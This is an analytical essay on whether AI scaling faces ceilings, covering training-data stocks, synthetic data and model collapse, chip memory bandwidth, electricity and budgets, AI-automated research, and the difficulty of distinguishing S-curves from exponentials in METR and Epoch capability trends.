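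A rough calculation gives a date within that range. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the stock of 300 trillion. The best amount of training data grows roughly with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the number of tokens grows about 2.2 times. At that rate, a training set would be as large as the whole stock near the end of 2027.

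The re-fitted Chinchilla formula puts the extra loss from training on limited text at 0.075 for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.023 for 36 trillion and 0.010 for 300 trillion. If no more than 300 trillion tokens were available, the formula suggests that a text-only model of unlimited size would stop 0.010 above the loss floor. That would be a hard ceiling on this kind of training, but only a fifteenth of Chinchilla's removable loss would remain. The formula is unreliable so far beyond the data it was fitted to, and the remaining loss could correspond to rare but very important skills.

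*Will scaling work* is written partly as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic claims that the field is short of data by a factor of 100,000, but that number depends on how much data human-level AI would need, which nobody can calculate. The sceptic's stronger argument is that reusing text and adding images or video each bring a one-off gain, while according to scaling laws the amount of data must keep growing exponentially.

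Experiments on repeated text support this. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models and found that *U* tokens of text, repeated *R* times after the first pass, are worth about

*U* + 15.4 *U* (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes of new text, and sixteen are worth about 10.6. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4. Repetition can therefore postpone the shortage by a few years at most, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some of that gain.

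### When synthetic data helps

Developers can also train on text that models generate, which is available in any quantity, but errors and omissions can accumulate. Suppose a phrase makes up one in every thousand phrases of human text, and a model generates a thousand phrases to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears among them. If it doesn't, a successor trained only on that sample cannot learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

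Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

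The outcome depends on whether the human text stays in the training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth has ten times the error of the first. When the data accumulate, the *i*th generation adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error. Language models showed the same contrast. The collapse that Shumailov and colleagues produced is therefore avoidable, because developers can keep training on the existing web.

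Training on synthetic data can avoid collapse without giving a model new abilities. A model's unchecked output contains no facts about the world that were missing from its training data, so new information has to come from elsewhere. A proof checker or a set of software tests can supply it by picking out the correct attempts, as in RL, and a stronger model can supply it through distillation. Rewriting human text also helps a model learn more of what the text contains. In the experiments with invented facts, varied examples worked far better than repeated statements. Synthetic data is therefore most useful for mathematics and programming, and a poor substitute where nobody can easily tell good output from bad.

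### Chips that wait for data

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that run large models on modest hardware, argues that AI faces a physical limit. *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (Appel, 2025) reproduces his complaint that people discuss AGI and scaling laws as abstract ideas and forget that "computation is physical." In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), he says that smaller transistors have improved the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than the efficiency of moving data between memory and processor.

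Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must perform about 300 operations on every byte it reads. When a model writes one token for one user, each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving 300 users together lets one read of the weights serve all of them, but the chip must still read each user's stored context separately, and long chains of thought make that context larger.

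Training does more computation with each read from memory, but waiting for data still slows it somewhat. *The Memory Wall Limits Everything*, a set of technical notes, cites measurements from 2018 in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of a model's operations but only 61% of its running time. Most of the remaining time went to simple operations that had to wait for data.

Dettmers thinks that chips stopped improving much in performance for their price around 2018, and that later gains came from features that can't be repeated indefinitely, such as lower precision. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, and going to 4-bit numbers doubles it again, but two more halvings would leave only one bit. In December 2025, he expected perhaps one or two more years of worthwhile scaling.

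Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply a week later, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). He noted that leading training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users often less than 10%. He also pointed out that the models people were using had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

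Fu's figures counter the claim that no more performance could be gained from chips in 2025, but they don't remove the limit Dettmers describes. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, which is one year's growth at the recent rate. Then doubling speed with 4-bit arithmetic would add about five months' growth. The possible gain is larger when models write answers, and RL would benefit because it spends much of its compute generating attempts. But Together AI rents out chips and sells the software skill that Fu recommends, so it has an interest in the optimistic view. The improvement in models during 2026 fits Fu's prediction about new clusters, but it doesn't refute Dettmers, because the one or two years in his forecast have not passed.

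### How large and how long one run can be

A developer can't keep adding chips to a training run forever, because each gradient descent update to the weights has to wait for the previous one. Each update also has to wait for data to travel through every layer and between chips. Using more chips means using more examples per update, and beyond some point the extra examples hardly improve the update.

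Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that, for a three-month run on the chips of the time, chip utilisation starts to fall seriously above about 10²⁸ operations, and a run of more than about 10³¹ is infeasible. The largest runs already exceed 10²⁶ operations, so with fivefold growth each year they would reach 10²⁸ in less than three years. The authors noted that models with fewer, wider layers, or methods that make good use of larger batches of examples, could raise both limits.

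Training for longer is only a partial solution. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date, and a run is stuck with the chips and algorithms available when it began. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* delivers effective compute proportional to

*T* e^(−*gT*)

which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, *g* is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months. A longer run would lose to a competitor who started later with better methods. If progress slowed, longer runs would make sense again.

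### Electricity and budgets

In August 2024, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI asked in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* how large a training run would be possible by the end of the decade. Their central estimates were:

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ |
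| Delays in moving data | 10³¹ |

The study found that power would limit training runs first, but would still allow one about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It expected a single site to supply 1–5 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, and a network of sites to supply 2–45 GW.

Developers are quickly approaching those levels. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State.

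Suppose a training run today used the whole of a 1 GW site. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and runs stay the same length, their power demand would rise about 3.6-fold a year. A run would need 5 GW in about fifteen months, early in 2028, and 45 GW in three years, which is one and a half times the capacity of all AI data centres in the Stanford count. Doubling the length of the run would halve the power it needs, but would delay reaching these levels by only six or seven months.

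Electricity supply grows far more slowly. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' annual use to rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or 14% a year, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Training's power use could grow faster than the total for a while by taking power from other uses. Developers can also generate their own electricity, usually from gas, or build where grids are expanding, as in the Gulf states. Local opposition may matter as much as engineering. US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections, according to Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026).

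Money becomes a limit slightly later. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly five times the 2023 figure, according to Entrepreneur Middle East. That is growth of about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for the cost of training runs. If the largest run costs $1 billion now, in about three and a half years it would cost about $72 billion, a tenth of the four companies' combined spending for 2026. The same chips also have to run experiments and serve customers, so training can't keep taking a larger share.

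If budgets stopped growing, compute would still rise as chips improved. The table shows how long a 49-fold increase in compute would take. According to the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, an increase of that size halves the removable loss.

| Growth in training compute | Years needed, compute alone | Years needed if algorithms also gain threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, the recent trend | 2.4 | 1.4 |
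| About 2.5-fold, with budgets rising 1.7-fold a year | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 1.49-fold, with a fixed budget | 9.8 | 2.6 |

A fixed budget would therefore make progress a little over half as fast, if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. That rate might fall, because many of the best improvements take large amounts of compute to discover or are useful only with large amounts of compute. If algorithms improved only 1.7-fold a year, the last figure would rise from 2.6 years to about four. A fixed limit on power would slow progress slightly more than a fixed budget, because energy efficiency improves a little more slowly than performance per dollar.

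### The AI100 panel's verdict

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, was published on 10 November 2026. In the first of its twelve takeaways, the panel attributes the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, but says scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

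According to Constantin, the panel sees shortages of new high-quality data and of affordable compute for frontier models. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which included Sara Hooker, whose company is betting against scaling.

The finding agrees with the estimates above about which inputs are getting scarce, but it doesn't show that AI has reached a ceiling. In its last takeaway, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues. Longer reasoning still needs a great deal of compute, as Ord pointed out, but it eases the shortage of text because a model can learn from its own checked attempts.

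The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its economic effects don't show in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Sellers of AI have done better, with Entrepreneur Middle East reporting that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $65 billion by August 2026. Future budget growth will depend on whether customers gain enough from AI to keep paying for it.

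### Whether AI can supply the research

Ideas also take more effort to find as a field matures. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips still improved steadily because companies kept hiring. AI companies can't expand their human research staff nearly as fast as their compute, but AI systems could do part of the work.

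Anthropic's own figures show this happening quickly. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In September, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, which makes its figures harder to check.

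AI can do a large share of research work and still speed up research only modestly. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the original time, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to do half the work instantly. Experiments also have to wait for chips, however fast an agent writes the code. Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

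The larger hope is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and so produces still better AI. Suppose each doubling of research effort yields *r* doublings in the ability of AI researchers, which counts as further effort. One initial doubling then leads to *r* more, then *r*², and so on. If *r* is 0.6, the series adds up to 2.5 doublings and progress stops there. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues without more outside resources until something else runs short.

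Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, which corresponds to an *r* below 1. Forecasters disagree about how long that will last. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, cites a November update from the AI Futures Project subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop of this kind that keeps accelerating.

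AI research automation could offset the shortages without causing an intelligence explosion. If budgets stopped growing and compute rose only 1.49-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about tenfold a year, up from threefold, to keep effective compute growing at its present rate. That is about twice the recent pace, measured in doublings per year.

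## Whether a ceiling would show in the trend before it is reached

People can count tokens, chips and gigawatts, so shortages of them give some warning. A hard ceiling at an unknown height is much more difficult to see coming, because a curve of AI progress heading for one looks almost the same as a curve without a limit until it has covered much of the distance.

### Two curves that start together

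The simplest S-curve, called a logistic curve, has a growth rate of

*r*(1 − *S*/*K*)

where *S* is its current value, *K* its ceiling and *r* its growth rate at the very beginning. While *S* is a small fraction of *K*, growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling it is half as fast.

Suppose an exponential and an S-curve both start at 1 with the same growth rate, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100. When the exponential has reached *E*, it is (*E* + 99)/100 times as high as the S-curve. With a doubling time of four months, the curves separate like this:

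| Months | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential divided by S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 12 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 27 | 101 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 33 | 325 | 77 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |

The S-curve is 10% below the exponential only once the exponential reaches about 12, after more than a year. It is half the exponential only when it reaches half its ceiling and has one doubling left.

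METR's time horizons are too uncertain to reveal gaps of this size early. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum thread, quotes an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is 4.2 times the estimate. If a point on the S-curve had the same error bar, the exponential would stay inside it until the S-curve had reached 77% of its ceiling. Small technical choices also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the March correction of up to 20% removed an unintended penalty from the fitting program. That correction could be twice the gap between the two curves after 14 months.

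Combining many models gives a more precise growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis posted on a forum, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. But an S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling grows only 10% more slowly than it did at first. That would lengthen the doubling time from 4.3 months to 4.8, which is still within the interval.

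Forecasters in other fields have made mistakes in both directions. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts how Pearl fitted a logistic curve to US census figures from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could never exceed 197 million. By 2020 it was about 331 million. Pearl had estimated the early growth rate and the midpoint almost perfectly, but he assumed that growth would slow as quickly as it had sped up, which makes the ceiling exactly twice the population at the midpoint. With the same numbers and a curve that slows more gradually, he would have predicted 317 million for 2020.

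Early forecasts of Spain's first wave of COVID-19 had the opposite error. In *Predictability* (2020), fits to the early data gave only a 26% probability that cases would peak. They peaked around 18 April, perhaps partly because the government had tightened its lockdown. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika outbreaks in Brazil, estimates of an epidemic's final size stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point.

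*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make this worse. An early ceiling in a curve fitted to noisy data is therefore weak evidence that a real ceiling is close.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Ge and colleagues report that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original study, also tried an S-curve but put the turning point far in the future.

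The S-curve fitted the past very well, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. However, Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizons, while METR minimised errors in their logarithms. The S-curve's fit therefore gave a 30-second error the same weight for GPT-2, which managed only tasks of a few seconds, as for a model with a horizon of two hours. As a result, the newest few models largely determined the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

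A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the curve implies a ceiling below about five hours. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes, which would raise the ceiling to perhaps seven or eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, exceeded both ceilings with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16.

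Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a horizon is the product of the base model's ability and the boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They proved that the product of several such curves can sustain growth until the last one reaches its turning point, after which growth levels off. Their fit put the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The model's projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

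Both projections were too low. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's revised horizon would have grown to about 10.6 hours by July 2026, but Mythos had passed that months earlier. METR's November update also showed no slowdown after the predicted turning point for reasoning, though five months is a short test. It is still plausible that progress depends on a succession of methods.

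The team's conclusions became firmer over the year. In their February paper, they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract repeats the claim that the turning point has passed.

The failure of this S-curve doesn't rule out one with a higher ceiling. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tested four patterns of growth, including exponential, faster than exponential and growth with a ceiling, and all four fit the data about equally well. On average, the exponential version reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, and one of the faster versions reached it in November 2027. The version with a ceiling almost never reached a one-month horizon.

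*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another essay on Scott Alexander's blog, ranks the Ge forecast first among examples of people seeing an S-curve too early. The others are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off and World Energy Outlook projections that solar installations would level off. Alexander argues that someone with no model of the underlying process should fall back on Lindy's law. He dates the scaling era to 2019, so he expects it to last about another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. This estimate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but it implies even odds of a change within seven years and doesn't indicate whether the change would be a slowdown or an acceleration.

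### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on a single test are even less suitable for finding a ceiling, because every test has its own. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted S-curves to the best scores on several benchmarks. The curve for MMLU levelled off at 94%, and the curve for HumanEval, a programming test, levelled off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. Even for MMLU, the S-curve did only slightly better than a straight line on a standard measure that weighs fit against complexity.

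The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get past this by combining many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_*b*, and assume that the model's score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_*b*(*C*ₘ − *D*_*b*)))

where α_*b* is larger if the benchmark's questions are of similar difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_*b* is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%. Software then finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that link their tests.

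Ho and colleagues found that the best capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The public index uses a different scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Epoch AI reports that the best score on this index has risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its September 2026 data show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the index shows no sign of levelling off.

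We still can't tell from the steady rise whether there is a ceiling, because the index has no natural unit. Suppose the best score rises from 120 to 135, 150 and 165 over three years. Someone could define a new index on which each 15-point gain on the old one halves the distance to 100. The same models would score 0, 50, 75 and 87.5, and the trend would approach 100 without reaching it. If the formula for predicting test results were adjusted to match, both indices would give the same predictions.

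METR measures time horizons in human working time, a unit that exists independently of the tests. Epoch AI's index has no such unit, which Fithian describes as the drawback of combining so many tests. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures are closely related, with one unit of capability multiplying the time horizon by about 40. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on a chart of the index and as an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. We can't tell from either shape how far away a limit is.

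The index can reveal a complete stall, since new models that did no better on difficult tests would get no higher scores. But it could keep rising while one important ability stood still, because it combines all its measurements into one number. *Frontier Lag* lists its components as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. New models could keep improving at all of these without ever learning from experience after training.

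### Earlier announcements of a wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might not last, and that better next-word prediction didn't amount to understanding or truthfulness. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 four months later, so the title was wrong if read as a forecast that progress was about to stop. His complaint about truthfulness has held up better, since models still state falsehoods. His call for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems has also held up better, if agents that run code count as hybrids.

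In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. At a conference in December, he said that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ho and colleagues' estimates allow a rough check of the claim. They put GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and that of GPT-4o, an earlier model that also answered without long reasoning, at 1.77. The difference is about seven months of progress at the average rate, so the larger model was a real improvement. But the reasoning model o1, released nearly three months before GPT-4.5, has an estimated capability of 2.28. The reports were right that more pre-training had become a poor investment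 compared with the alternative, but any readers who took them to mean that AI as a whole had stopped improving were mistaken.

When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and other commentators asked whether AI would get much better at all. Ho and colleagues estimated its capability at 2.65, against 2.51 for o3. That gap represents about three months of average progress, and o3 was less than four months old, so GPT-5 was close to the trend, though the critics were right that it was not a sudden leap to general intelligence. It disappointed people partly because OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in earlier models. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which makes it a poor test of whether much larger training runs still help.

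These claims held up best where they concerned one method or one weakness, and failed where people extended them to the whole field.

Forecasts of rapid progress have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Software became very good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. By then models outscored most people on many exams, but they still failed at long projects that people complete routinely. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen across the software industry, though his own company reported a share above 80% by May 2026.

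Specialists have also underestimated the pace of progress. On 14 January, Cotra published forecasts for 2026, and wrote the following month that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### What experts expect

The most widely cited survey on the question is in a panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, there were 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies.

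The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is slightly misleading about the result, because the question covered all current AI approaches and not just language models. The answers also don't show when respondents expected AGI. Someone who expected a crucial new idea next year, and AGI the year after, could still have answered "very unlikely". The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted scaling alone would lead to AGI, but not that they expected progress to stop. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models trained by RL to reason at length were new, and some members may have changed their minds since.

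Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence and not a poll, found little agreement about progress to 2030.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question allowed for any method, so neither the dates nor the remaining 20% measures belief in a ceiling on current methods. A war, a ban or a dispute over the definition could also prevent agreement by 2100. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert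 is substantially underestimating progress.
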